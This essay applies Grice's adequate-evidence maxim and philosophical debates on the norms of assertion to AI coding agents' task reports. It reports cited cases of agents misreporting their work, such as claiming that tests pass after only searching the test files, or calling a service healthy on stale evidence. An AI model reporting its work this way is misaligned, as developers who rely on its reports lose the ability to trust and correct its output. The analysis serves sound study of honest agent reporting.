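# Grice's adequate-evidence maxim and what an AI agent's task report implies about checking

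## Task reports and Grice's account of conversation

The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) set out the adequate-evidence maxim, a rule of conversation, in lectures at Harvard in 1967: "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Grice had conversation between people in mind, but the rule now also bears on the reports that AI agents write. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by itself. It opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the results, and at the end writes a message about what it has done. Sometimes the message is only "Done. Tests pass." Most readers will assume that the agent did some checking, even though the message doesn't mention any.

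A task report is the message an AI agent writes to tell its user, or another agent, what it did and what resulted. The trace is the full record of the agent's actions and the output its tools returned. The agent writes the report, but the surrounding software records the trace as each action happens.

### Why readers go by the report

Task reports are usually too short to cover everything the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their action logs in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. That figure is probably too high, because the language model that matched claims to actions tended to err in the agent's favor. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not treat brevity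 as a fault in itself (a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log). Still, the reader has to take the remaining actions on trust or look them up.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent at work. One said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" Several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and one explained that test results are easier to review than code. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, so developers may check more carefully when more is at stake. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in a study of only four engineers, who had an agent write a script.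 Their attention declined as the agent worked, and afterwards none could say how many functions the script contained.

Reading more of the record does not always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies. In the first, twelve people supervised an agent working in a web browser while a running log of its steps appeared on the screen. They found the log long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant read in the log that three items had gone into a shopping cart and believed it, although only two had.

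Agents also read task reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that when a job spans several sessions, the agent that resumes it starts from notes on what earlier sessions did. A wrong claim that the first reader misses may therefore never be checked again. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records established. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back, and 22.58% of them involved an agent misreporting its own work.

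### Saying and implicating

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from an exchange in which A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. B answers that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. In Grice's strict sense of "say", which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, B has said that the friend has not been to prison. B has also conveyed something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal. Grice coined the verb "implicate" and the noun "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it. The hearer works out an implicature by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

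Most implicatures are more ordinary than that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party. She replies, "I have to work," and Alan takes her to mean that she is not going, though her sentence is only about work. If Barb does have to work but plans to go to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him.

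In Grice's own everyday example, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so he implicates that it is open, or at least may be. He could cancel, or withdraw, this implicature without contradicting what he said by adding "but I don't know whether it's open."

The implicature is not part of what the sentence means, so one can be true while the other is false. For example, there may be a garage round the corner that closed years ago. Grice lists this possibility among the general features of conversational implicature.

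### The Cooperative Principle and its maxims

The hearer in these cases assumes that the speaker is following what Grice calls the Cooperative Principle. People who talk together usually have some accepted purpose, and each is expected to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. The principle covers more specific rules, called maxims, which Grice sorts into four categories with names borrowed from Kant.

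Under Quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and, Grice adds with some doubt, no more. Relation has the single maxim "Be relevant". Under Manner, a speaker should be clear, brief, orderly and unambiguous. Grice thinks the same expectations govern practical work. In his examples, if you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I am mixing a cake, I do not expect you to hand me a good book.

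Quality is the category that matters most for task reports. It has a general rule, which Grice calls a supermaxim, and two specific maxims beneath it:

- Supermaxim: "Try to make your contribution one that is true."
- First maxim: "Do not say what you believe to be false."
- Second maxim: "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

In Grice's kitchen example, someone who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt. The example can be extended to two helpers who hand over salt, one as a joke and the other after grabbing an unlabelled jar without tasting it. Both let the cook down, but only the joker knows that it is salt. The joker breaks the analogue of Grice's first maxim, against saying what one believes to be false, while the other helper breaks that of the second, against saying what one lacks adequate evidence for. Grice remarks that the first maxim perhaps does not belong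 on the list, since the other maxims apply only once a speaker meets it. He makes no such remark about the second, and he does not explain how much evidence is adequate.

Habit partly explains why a hearer assumes that a speaker follows the maxims, but Grice finds that explanation dull. For a time he was drawn to the idea that conversation rests on something like a contract. If your car has broken down and I walk past, you may faintly hope for help. Once I have joined you under the hood, you expect much more of me, unless I seem to be an incompetent meddler. Grice gave up the idea as a general theory because it does not fit quarrels and letters. He hoped instead to show that anyone who cares about giving and getting information has reason to want conversation to follow the maxims, and he admitted that he had not yet shown it.

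A task report fits the abandoned idea fairly well. The user has asked for something, the agent has taken it on, and both the work and the message about it serve the user's purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), Grice had in mind situations in which the parties communicate to reach a shared goal and know that they are doing so. Delegated work looks like a clear case, at least from the user's side. Grice also concedes that he framed the maxims as if talk served only to exchange information, and that they need widening to cover talk that directs what others do. Task reports both inform and direct, since a developer who reads one then accepts the change, rejects it or looks closer.

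### Four ways of failing a maxim

A speaker can fall short of a maxim in several ways. Grice names four, in a list that he does not present as complete.

A speaker may opt out of a maxim by showing that he will not cooperate as it requires, for example, by saying "my lips are sealed." An agent opts out when it writes that it will not repeat the contents of a password file.

A speaker may face a clash, where he cannot meet one maxim without breaking another. In Grice's example, a traveller planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the traveller needs. The best explanation is that the speaker does not know the town, so naming one would break the adequate-evidence maxim. Similarly, an agent that writes "fixed on my copy; I have no access to the live site" tells the user less than they need because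 it has no evidence about the live site.

A speaker may flout a maxim, which means breaking it so openly that the hearer looks for some other point in the remark. Irony works this way, as when someone says "X is a fine friend" of a man who has just betrayed him. Grice finds it hard to think of cases where a speaker flouts the adequate-evidence maxim. His one example is a man who says that someone's wife is "probably deceiving him this evening", in a tone that makes it plain he has no particular grounds. The hearer concludes that the speaker means something about her character.

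A speaker may also break the maxim "quietly and unostentatiously". Grice calls this violating the maxim, and says that in some cases the speaker will then be liable to mislead. When a speaker opts out of a maxim or flouts it, the hearer can see that something is missing, and he can often work this out when maxims clash. A quiet violation gives him no sign, so he assumes that the speaker has met the maxim and draws the usual conclusions. A task report that lacks adequate evidence will nearly always be a violation of this kind, because a bare "Tests pass" looks the same whatever evidence the agent has.

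### One report, four histories

Suppose a software project has a bug in its date parser, the code that reads dates. The project has 240 tests, short programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the right answers. Twelve of them test the date parser. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent edits the code and reports, "Done. Tests pass." It believes this, and all 240 tests would pass if anyone ran them. Four different traces could have led to this report.

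- **History A:** the agent ran all 240 tests after its last edit, and they passed.
- **History B:** it ran only the 12 parser tests after its last edit, and they passed.
- **History C:** it ran all 240, they passed, and it then made one more edit.
- **History D:** it ran nothing, and judged from reading the code that the tests would pass.

Cases similar to histories B, C and D have occurred in real sessions. One agent in the collection that Yang and colleagues studied had rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. As in B, the check was genuine but covered less than the claim. In a case close to C, another agent sent off a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", but the health result belonged to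 an older version and the new one had not yet started. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) sets out two questions for such cases: whether the checking reached the intended operation, and whether that operation produced the evidence behind the claim of completion. In B no check reached the other 228 tests, and in C the evidence came from code that the agent has since changed.

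Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a case that almost exactly matches D. The agent reported "All tests pass." Its log shows twelve actions, and every command among them was a text search through the test files. The agent never ran the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that in this and similar cases the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described.

The claims in the plugin and deployment cases turned out to be false, so it is easy to say what was wrong with them. In the date-parser example, the report is true in every history, so any fault in B, C or D must be something other than falsehood.

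### Truth, belief and evidence

Three questions about a task report are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the agent believes it, and whether the agent has the evidence the reader assumes it has. They correspond to the three rules under Quality, except that the third also depends on the reader's expectations. Here, an agent believes a claim if it treats the claim as settled in its reasoning and in what it does next, a definition that requires no theory of machine minds.

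Any of these answers can differ from the others. An agent can have solid evidence for one claim and report a different claim that is false. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, saw 225 tests pass, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the user did not have what he had asked for. An agent that fails at a task can also report the failure accurately. Yang and colleagues conclude that success at the task and faithful reporting are distinct properties, and that evidence of success does not establish that the report is faithful.

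Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count a report as an overclaim when the agent's own trace contradicts what it reports having done, for instance when it claims to have read a file that it never opened. This definition does not depend on what the agent intended or on whether the delivered work is correct.

For "Done. Tests pass." the first two answers are the same in every history: the report is true and the agent believes it. The third is harder, and researchers' criteria differ on it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich marked "All tests pass" as unsupported because the log showed no action of the kind the claim described. The definition that Smyth and colleagues use might not cover history D at all, because "Tests pass" does not state that the agent ran anything, so the trace does not contradict it. Yang and colleagues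 told their annotators that a missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful; the claim also had to conflict with the evidence or assert more than the records established. In history D, the dispute is over whether "Tests pass" asserts more than the agent can establish by reading the code.

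## How much evidence is adequate

Grice did not define "adequate", so his maxim does not settle whether the agent had enough evidence for its report in histories B, C and D. Most philosophers who have filled this gap ask what a speaker needs before asserting a claim, which means putting it forward as true. Some say the speaker must know that the claim is true. Others say a well-founded belief, or even a best guess, is enough.

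### From the literal wording to knowledge

Read literally, the rules under Quality demand very little. Benton points out in *Gricean Quality* that a speaker could obey them without believing what he says. Someone who has some evidence for a claim but has not made up his mind does not believe the claim is false, so he keeps to the first maxim. If he regards his evidence as adequate and is trying to get things right, he keeps to the other two rules as well. On this reading, an agent could report "Tests pass" without having made up its mind whether they do. The best argument for the literal reading is that Grice chose his wording carefully, as Benton himself stresses, and could easily have written "believe" or "know".

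Benton finds the literal reading too weak to fit the way people talk. In one of his examples, Martin says that a defendant was innocent, admits when asked that he doesn't believe it, and then repeats it. His listener doesn't know how to take the remark.

On a stronger reading, the speaker must believe the claim and have good reasons for it. The main advantage of this reading is that it excuses a speaker who has good reasons but turns out to be wrong. Suppose the agent ran all 240 tests after its last edit, and a fault in the testing software caused it to print "240 passed" when one test had failed. The agent's report that all the tests passed would be false, but it is hard to see what the agent should have done differently.

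The knowledge norm is stricter still, because it allows one to assert something only if one knows it. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the agent with the faulty testing software would break this rule, though it would have a good excuse. Benton notes that Gazdar proposed rewriting Grice's rules of Quality along roughly these lines. Timothy Williamson, the norm's best-known defender, argues that the norm is part of what makes an act an assertion, much as the rules of a game are part of what makes it that game.

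Much of the evidence for the knowledge norm comes from ordinary conversation. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, observes that "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, even one that isn't about the speaker. His two-year-old daughter asked him this when he said the family would reach the hospital in ten minutes. "Do you know what time it is?" also works as well as "What time is it?" as a way to ask the time, and "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd. These observations make sense if people take a speaker to know what he asserts.

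Benton adds evidence from Grice's own examples. In the "South of France" example, where the adequate-evidence maxim keeps the speaker from naming a town, Grice writes that the speaker implicates that he does not *know* which town it is. Benton argues that "know" would be a strange word choice if the maxim required less than knowledge. A journal referee suggested that Grice may have chosen it for brevity, but Benton answers that Grice was often willing to be long-winded to be exact.

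Benton also considers the reply "I don't know," which doesn't help the questioner but which nobody finds irrelevant. He explains that the speaker is pointing out that he lacks what he needs to answer. If good evidence were enough to answer, his lack of knowledge wouldn't matter. The same seems true of agents. A developer who asks "Do the tests pass?" will accept "I don't know, I haven't run them," even from an agent that has read the code and expects them to pass.

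These observations favor the knowledge norm but don't rule out a justified-belief norm. In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel report a reply from Igor Douven. People with good reasons for a belief usually think they know it, so "How do you know?" may be the normal way to ask for reasons. Likewise, "I don't know" could be the normal way to admit having no good reasons to offer.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the standard of evidence is fixed. Sanford Goldberg holds that what counts as adequate varies with what the parties need and expect, and he traces this flexibility to the Cooperative Principle. Benton objects that Quality cannot get its force from that principle, because hearers must presume that a speaker respects Quality before they can use the other maxims to work out what the speaker means. Stokke gives a counterexample in *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation*.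 Louise asks Thelma whether she is OK to drive, and Thelma replies, "I haven't been drinking." Louise knows that this is a lie but still understands Thelma to mean that she is OK to drive. Stokke discusses only truthfulness and sets the adequate-evidence maxim aside, but the example weakens Benton's objection and therefore one reason for thinking that the standard cannot vary.

### The case for a weaker rule

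In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) argue that nearly everyone in this debate has set the standard too high. They collect assertions that sound ordinary although the speaker is far from certain. In one case, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam answers, "He'll bring Indian." In another, 98 people have accepted invitations to a gala, and the host says that 98 guests will be there. If each guest independently has a 1% chance of staying away, the chance that all of them come is 0.99 to the power of 98, or about 37%.

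"Tests pass" has the same structure as the claim about the gala, because it covers 240 tests at once. An agent that was 99.9% sure of each test, and treated them as independent, should be only about 79% sure that they all pass. (Real tests are not independent, since a bad edit often breaks several together, so the true figure would usually be higher.)

Mandelkern and Dorst explain their cases as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Liam could have said that John will bring something for dinner, which is certain but useless. A more specific answer is riskier but worth more if it is right. They propose that speakers say the strongest thing they believe about the question at hand, where a belief may be no more than a best guess.

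One objection is that these speakers are predicting or guessing, and that real assertion requires more. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that nobody has found a way to tell predictions or guesses from assertions without assuming the stricter rule. Their examples also differ from task reports because Liam and his listener both know that nobody can be sure what John will bring, whereas an agent can usually find out whether the tests pass by running one command. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that in some settings accuracy matters so much that people should say only what they are certain of.

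Oppy argues in *Norms of Assertion* that the only rule of assertion is not to assert what one does not believe, so assertion has no rule about evidence. Someone who asserts a thing on poor grounds made his mistake earlier, in coming to believe it. Oppy bases this view on the purpose of assertion. Because people are fallible and start from different background beliefs, they can seldom just pass information to one another. But they can put their beliefs forward for others to criticize, which improves everyone's beliefs as long as people say what they really think.

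Oppy contrasts this with an imaginary community whose members detect facts perfectly but rarely come into direct contact with them. Assertion there would mainly pass on information, and Oppy grants that it would need a stricter rule. Delegated work is a little like that community, because the agent can see the test results, while the developer usually has not looked at them and wants the result rather than a debate about it. Oppy also allows for special kinds of assertion that have to meet higher standards, and a task report is a good candidate for one of these.

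### Applying the readings to the four histories

Since the agent has a true belief in every history, the readings differ only over its evidence:

| Reading | A: ran all 240 after the last edit | B: ran only the 12 parser tests | C: ran all 240, then edited again | D: ran nothing, read the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Proper | Open until someone defines "adequate" | Open, as in B | Open, as in B |
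| Justified belief | Proper | Proper if the fix is unlikely to affect the other 228 | Proper if the last edit is unlikely to matter | Proper only if reading the code gives strong reasons |
| Knowledge | Proper | Proper only if the agent knows that the other 228 are unaffected | Proper only if the agent knows that the last edit broke nothing | Improper, unless the reading is as good as a proof |
| Best guess (Mandelkern and Dorst) | Proper | Proper where a best guess is welcome | Proper where a best guess is welcome | Proper where a best guess is welcome |
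| Belief alone (Oppy) | Proper | Proper | Proper | Proper |

A is acceptable on every reading. On the two middle readings, whether B and C are acceptable depends on details the developer cannot see in the report. If the last edit in C only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, the agent may still know that the tests pass, but if the edit changed how the parser handles leap years, the earlier test run is much weaker evidence.

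*Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) adapts Grice's maxims for conversations between people and AI. Its version of Quality requires a response to be factual, to have adequate evidence "whenever possible", and to reflect what the speaker knows to be true. It does not define "adequate", so it does not settle the question either. The paper also adds a maxim of transparency, which requires a speaker to make clear the limits of its knowledge, including its evidence. An agent in history D could largely meet that maxim by writing "I haven't run the tests," whichever reading of "adequate" is correct.

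### Ninety-seven in a hundred

Suppose the agent in history D has made 100 similar edits without testing them, and 97 turned out to pass. Does that record entitle it to say "Tests pass"?

Lotteries give some reason to doubt that a 97% success rate is adequate evidence. In a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.95% chance of losing. Yet after the draw, before anyone has seen the result, "Your ticket lost" sounds improper from someone who knows only the odds. The agent's 3% risk of error is sixty times the 0.05% risk in the lottery. Its true success rate is also uncertain, because 100 cases give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 91.5% to 99.4%. The risk also accumulates over many reports. If each has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, an agent that makes 23 reports has a slightly less than even chance of being right every time.

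Williamson concludes from lotteries that a probability short of 1 never justifies an assertion by itself. Oppy thinks this would rule out far too much. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that a chair will pass through the wall after someone shuts the door on it, but people can still properly say that there is a chair in the next room. Mandelkern and Dorst question the intuition that the odds alone can't justify saying a ticket will lose. In their example, Miriam has bought a lottery ticket instead of saving for retirement, and Lucy tells her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" That sounds reasonable, though Lucy is going only by the odds.

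A test run seems to do more for a report than raise the probability that it is right. Suppose a test suite fails at random in 5% of runs even when the code is sound. An agent runs it once, sees it pass and reports "Tests pass." The chance that the developer's own run will pass is at most 95%, which is lower than the 97% for the untested edit if that project's tests have no random failures. Even so, the report seems more proper from the agent that ran the tests. Part of the reason may be that "Tests pass" can also mean that they passed on that occasion, which the agent saw.

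The other part is the kind of evidence the agent has. One way to measure it is the likelihood ratio, the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability if the claim is false. The record of 100 earlier edits would be the same whether or not the new edit is sound, so its ratio for this edit is 1. The agent can learn from it how often such edits pass, but nothing specific to this one. A full run of a reliable suite would almost certainly have failed if the edit had broken one of the tests, so a pass has a very high ratio.

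Here, a check is an action that could have shown the claim to be false. Some checks are too weak to add much evidence. Suppose 3% of edits introduce a fault that makes the test suite fail in only one run out of five. Sound code always passes and faulty code passes 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a single pass is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25. One pass lowers the probability of a fault from 3% to about 2.4%, and ten passes lower it to about 0.3%. Running the tests can reveal such a fault, but the agent would have to run them several times to learn much.

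Adequacy therefore seems to depend on both the kind of evidence and its strength. The agent needs a check on this particular edit that has a good chance of exposing a fault if there is one. In histories B and C, the tests the agent ran could not have exposed every fault in the finished code. The agent in D looked at this particular edit, so it has more than a record to go on. But if it overlooked a mistake when writing the code, it may well overlook the same mistake when reading it. The record by itself supports a different report, such as "Edits like this one usually pass."

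### Experiments on proper assertion

Several researchers have asked ordinary speakers when someone should make an assertion. In *The test of truth* (2013), Turri told 66 people in the United States about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember and keeps an inventory that she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A guest asks whether she has a certain Rolex, and the inventory lists one. In one version she has the watch, and in the other the inventory is wrong. The participants judged whether she should tell the guest that she has it. Across this and five related studies, when the evidence was good, nearly everyone approved of true assertions and most people rejected false ones.

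Turri's 2016 book describes a more direct test of the knowledge norm. An employee asks Mallory, who manages a farmers' market, whether avocados contain vitamin K. Among participants told that she knew they do, nearly all thought she should say so, compared with almost none of those told that she did not know. The odds of a favorable answer were nearly 350 times higher when she knew, enough to turn 5% approval into 95%. The gap remained very large when both versions mentioned that Mallory believed the claim, or that she had evidence for it.

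Reuter and Brössel suspected that the wording of Maria's story had influenced the answers. They gave 213 people a version in which she tells the guest that she has the watch and is wrong. When the story mentioned that she knew her database was fallible, 18.5% agreed that she *should* tell the guest she had it, and 76.9% that she was *permitted* to. When the story left this out, 62.5% chose "should" and 87.8% "permitted". Reuter and Brössel conclude that assertion requires justified belief but not truth.

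In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri responded by repeating his original experiment with and without the sentence about fallibility. The sentence made no difference. The analysis included 210 people. Among those who read that Maria had the watch, 92.7% thought she should say so, compared with 18.8% of those who read that she did not. Turri points out that Reuter and Brössel had made other changes to the story, such as describing the database as malfunctioning. He added the sentence without those changes, so his experiment is the better test of whether it matters. But he asked only what Maria should say, so he did not test the large difference that Reuter and Brössel found between "should" and "permitted".

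Kneer, in *The norm of assertion*, found more support for justified belief. In one of his four experiments, 337 people each read one of three versions of a story about June, who looks at a station clock that shows 5.30. The clock works in one version, but in the other two it stopped weeks ago without June realizing. When the stopped clock happened to be right, only 38% of those asked what June should say thought she knew the time, yet 95% thought she should say it was 5.30. When the real time was 4.18, 65% still thought she should say 5.30, and 85% of those asked whether saying so was appropriate or permitted approved. Kneer adds that Marsili and Wiegmann had consistent results in work then in preparation. Turri replies that follow-up studies found a flaw in Kneer's experiments, and that most people again rejected false assertions once it was fixed.

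Most of this disagreement is about false assertions that rest on good evidence. In the date-parser example, the report is true but the evidence is in doubt, and experiments on cases closer to that one largely agree. Kneer asked 149 people about Carlos, who tells a traveler at an airport that the flight to Paris leaves from gate 24. When Carlos had read this on the departures monitor, 93% approved. When he had only a hunch, 16% approved, although 85% accepted that he believed it. Reuter and Brössel described Robert, who says that Jill is at a party because he has forgotten that she told him she wasn't going. Jill does turn out to be there, but only 17.1% thought that Robert was permitted to say so.

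One of the studies in Turri's book also uses a claim that is true in every version of the story. The health department has botched a test and declared the water at a beach unsafe, though it is safe. Alicia tests the water herself. Participants agreed that she should tell other people it is safe if they had read that she knew it was. They disagreed if they had read that she only thought it was safe, or even that she was certain.

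Being right and being confident were therefore not enough for most participants. It is less clear how they would have judged the agent. Carlos had only a hunch and Robert had forgotten what Jill told him, whereas the agent in history D has at least read the code. History C resembles the stopped-clock story, except that June does not know the clock has stopped, while the agent made the edit that put its test result out of date. The participants were also judging people, and they might hold a machine that can run the tests in seconds to a higher standard.

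Some evidence suggests that people demand stronger grounds for saying something than for thinking it. In a second experiment with 399 people, Turri asked whether Maria's evidence justified her in *thinking* that she had the watch, or in *saying* so. The odds of a favorable answer were about 3.5 times lower for saying. If that holds more generally, the agent in D could reasonably believe that the tests pass and still have too little evidence to report it.

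### Another agent's word

An agent sometimes gives part of its task to a subagent, a second agent that reports back to it. Suppose a subagent fixes the date parser and reports "Tests pass" to the main agent, which repeats the claim to the developer without running anything itself. The main agent's evidence is then the subagent's task report.

People seem to accept someone else's word as grounds for an assertion. In another version of the party story, Jill has told Robert that she is coming and then changes her mind. Reuter and Brössel found that 81.0% of participants thought he was permitted to say that she was there, although he was wrong. But Jill was talking about her own plans, and Robert had no reason to doubt her. A main agent often has reason to doubt what it is told, since more than a third of the reports that Yang and colleagues examined contained unfaithful claims.

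On the justified-belief reading, a claim can gain support by being passed on. The subagent may have run no tests and have poor reasons for its report. If its earlier reports were all accurate, the main agent may still have good reasons to believe it without running the tests itself. The main agent could then properly assert to the developer what the subagent had asserted improperly.

The knowledge norm does not have this consequence. Turri argues that the point of assertion is to transmit knowledge, which speakers can do only if they have it. If the subagent ran all 240 tests after its last edit, as in history A, the main agent can come to know the result from its report and pass that knowledge on. If the subagent only read the code, as in history D, it probably has no knowledge to transmit, and repeating the claim does not create any.

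Relaying a claim word for word does not make it less likely to be true, but main agents often combine several reports. If three subagents each report success based on a 97% success record, and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is about 91%. The main agent may then write "Everything works" without having checked any of it.

The main agent can avoid the problem by running the tests itself or by checking the subagent's trace for a test run after the last edit. If it can do neither, it can write "The subagent reports that the tests pass." Like "Somewhere in the South of France," this gives the reader less information than they wanted, but the main agent has adequate evidence for it on any of the readings.

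## How a plain report comes to imply a check

A developer who reads "Tests pass" usually concludes that the agent has adequate evidence that the tests pass (the evidence inference) and, more specifically, that it ran them (the implied verification). Either conclusion can be right when the other is wrong. An agent that changed only a comment may have excellent evidence that the tests still pass without running them. An agent that ran an unreliable test suite once may still lack adequate evidence that the tests pass.

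Philosophers have argued mostly about the evidence inference, since people draw it from almost any statement, whether it concerns tests or trains.

### From a statement to the evidence for it

The idea that a statement implies good grounds is older than Grice's maxims. Silva (2020), in *Rethinking Implicatures*, traces it to two of Grice's colleagues in an Oxford discussion group. J. O. Urmson held, in *Parenthetical verbs* (1952), that people who communicate presuppose that a speaker has some ground for what he states. Two years later, P. H. Nowell-Smith described rules of "contextual implication", by which a speaker who states something implies that he believes it and has good reasons for it. Both allowed exceptions, Nowell-Smith for irony and Urmson for a speaker who repeats in disbelief what someone else said.

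According to Silva, these rules became Grice's maxims of Quality and Relation. Urmson and Nowell-Smith held that a speaker implies having good grounds, whereas Grice held that a hearer presumes the speaker has them in order to work out what the speaker implies.

In "Further Notes on Logic and Conversation", in a passage Benton quotes, Grice denied that someone who says a thing implicates that he believes it. For Grice, an assumption counts as an implicature only if it is "nontrivially required" to maintain that the speaker is following the maxims, and he excludes the assumption that the speaker is following some particular maxim. He argues that to suppose a speaker believes what he says is just to suppose that he is following the first maxim of Quality. He also appeals to ordinary usage, in which someone who says it is raining expresses the belief that it is, and it would be odd to say he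 had "suggested" that he believed it.

The passage discusses only belief, but its argument about triviality also applies to evidence, and fits it even better. Supposing that a speaker has adequate evidence is the same as supposing that he is obeying the second maxim, whereas he can obey the first without believing what he says.

The argument from usage carries over less well to evidence, because we don't talk of expressing evidence as we talk of expressing beliefs, and "You implied that you had grounds for that" is ordinary English. Usage therefore gives Urmson and Nowell-Smith some support, even though the evidence inference is not an implicature under Grice's definition.

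Grice's restriction still allows a report to imply that the agent ran the tests. An agent can obey the second maxim without running them, for example by reading the results of someone else's run, so supposing that it ran them goes beyond supposing that it obeyed the maxim. That further supposition needs to be justified separately.

Many later writers think Grice was wrong to exclude belief and evidence from implicature. Haziza (2021), in *Assertion, Implicature, and Iterated Knowledge*, lists several, including the linguist Stephen Levinson. In Haziza's example, Ann asks where Carlos is and Bob answers, "He's in his office." Ann assumes that Bob is following Quality and concludes that he believes what he said. Haziza compares this with "I ate most of the pizza," where the hearer assumes that the speaker is being as informative as required and concludes that the speaker did not eat all of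 it. Haziza also accepts the knowledge norm, so on this account Bob implicates that he *knows* where Carlos is.

The comparison has a weakness. The hearer of the pizza remark learns something that isn't already in the maxims of Quantity, whereas the conclusion that Bob has evidence only repeats Ann's starting assumption. Silva does not think this matters. On Silva's account, an implicature is a relation like the one between an argument's premises and its conclusion, and a conclusion can follow from its premises however obvious it is. Silva argues that Grice's point about usage makes sense only if implying is a deliberate act of suggestion.

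Haziza also argues that a speaker may implicate only what he knows. If every assertion implicates that the speaker knows it to be true, then the speaker must also know that he knows it, and the same reasoning applies at each further level. Haziza welcomes this as support for the thesis that anyone who knows something knows that he knows it. Many philosophers reject that thesis, and they can avoid this argument for it by agreeing with Grice that asserting something does not implicate knowing it.

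### Moore's paradox

A speaker can normally cancel an implicature. "Most" suggests "not all", for example, but a speaker can say "Most of the students were there, in fact they all were." Gunlogson, in *De-Maxim-izing Quality*, objects that inferences from Quality can't be cancelled this way. To Gunlogson, "The cat is outside, though I don't believe that it is" sounds much more like "May or Joanna will be there, and perhaps neither," where the second half contradicts the first.

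The sentence about the cat is an example of Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence is absurd but not contradictory, because the cat may be outside while the speaker believes otherwise. The absurdity disappears when the sentence is about someone else's belief, as in "The cat is outside, though Jack doesn't believe it is."

The equivalent in a task report is "Tests pass, but I have no evidence that they do." Both halves could be true of an agent that made an edit and reported success without even rereading the code. A developer who later read the trace could write "The tests pass, but the agent had no evidence that they did" without absurdity, because the sentence is absurd only when the agent writes it about itself in the present tense.

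Moore's own explanation, as Silva reports it, was that the speaker implies in the first half what he denies in the second. Grice would say that the speaker expresses a belief and then disowns it. Benton extends Grice's explanation to "It's raining, but I don't know that it is," where the speaker purports to express knowledge. Each explanation can also cover evidence. They all put a claim to have evidence in the first half, but differ on how it gets there. A developer who received such a report would probably believe the second half and disregard the first. Haziza's suggested reason is that people are more reliable about their own ignorance than about the matter they are ignorant of.

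Kissine (2008), in *Assertoric Commitments*, argues that a speaker can cancel the commitment to having a justification, but not the commitment to truth. In one example, from the philosopher Robert Brandom, a man calls John a liar, admits that he can't say what makes him think so, and adds that he would bet his life on it. He has still made an assertion. Similarly, it would be strange but not absurd for an agent to report, "Tests pass. I can't say what makes me think so, but I'm sure of it."

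However, "what makes me think so" presupposes that something does. The man admits only that he cannot state his reasons. If he said "John is a liar, but I have no reason to think so," the absurdity would return. The example therefore shows that a speaker can withdraw the offer to produce his evidence without withdrawing the claim to have some.

Haziza answers the objection about cancelling with a distinction from Grice. A speaker can cancel an implicature explicitly by adding words, or the context can cancel it by keeping it from arising. Haziza argues that some genuine implicatures can be cancelled only by context. When Ann says that Dan is honest and Bob replies, "And I'm the Queen of England," Bob conveys that he disagrees, and he cannot sensibly add, "But I agree with you." At a meeting of monarchs, though, the actual queen could say the same words without conveying disagreement. Haziza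 finds that Quality works the same way. If Bob says he looks tired because he had a million exams to grade, nobody concludes that he believes the number.

Gunlogson describes a similar effect in jokes. Someone who hears a joke about three men on a desert island does not take the teller to believe the men exist. Gunlogson calls this suspension and distinguishes it from cancelling. Ordinary cancelling removes the inference but leaves the assertion, so someone who says that most of the students were there and adds "in fact they all were" has still asserted that most were there. In suspension, the context removes the assertion too. Bob does not assert that he graded a million exams, the joke teller does not assert that the men exist, and an agent that writes "Tests pass" in a sample report for a manual has not reported that any tests pass.

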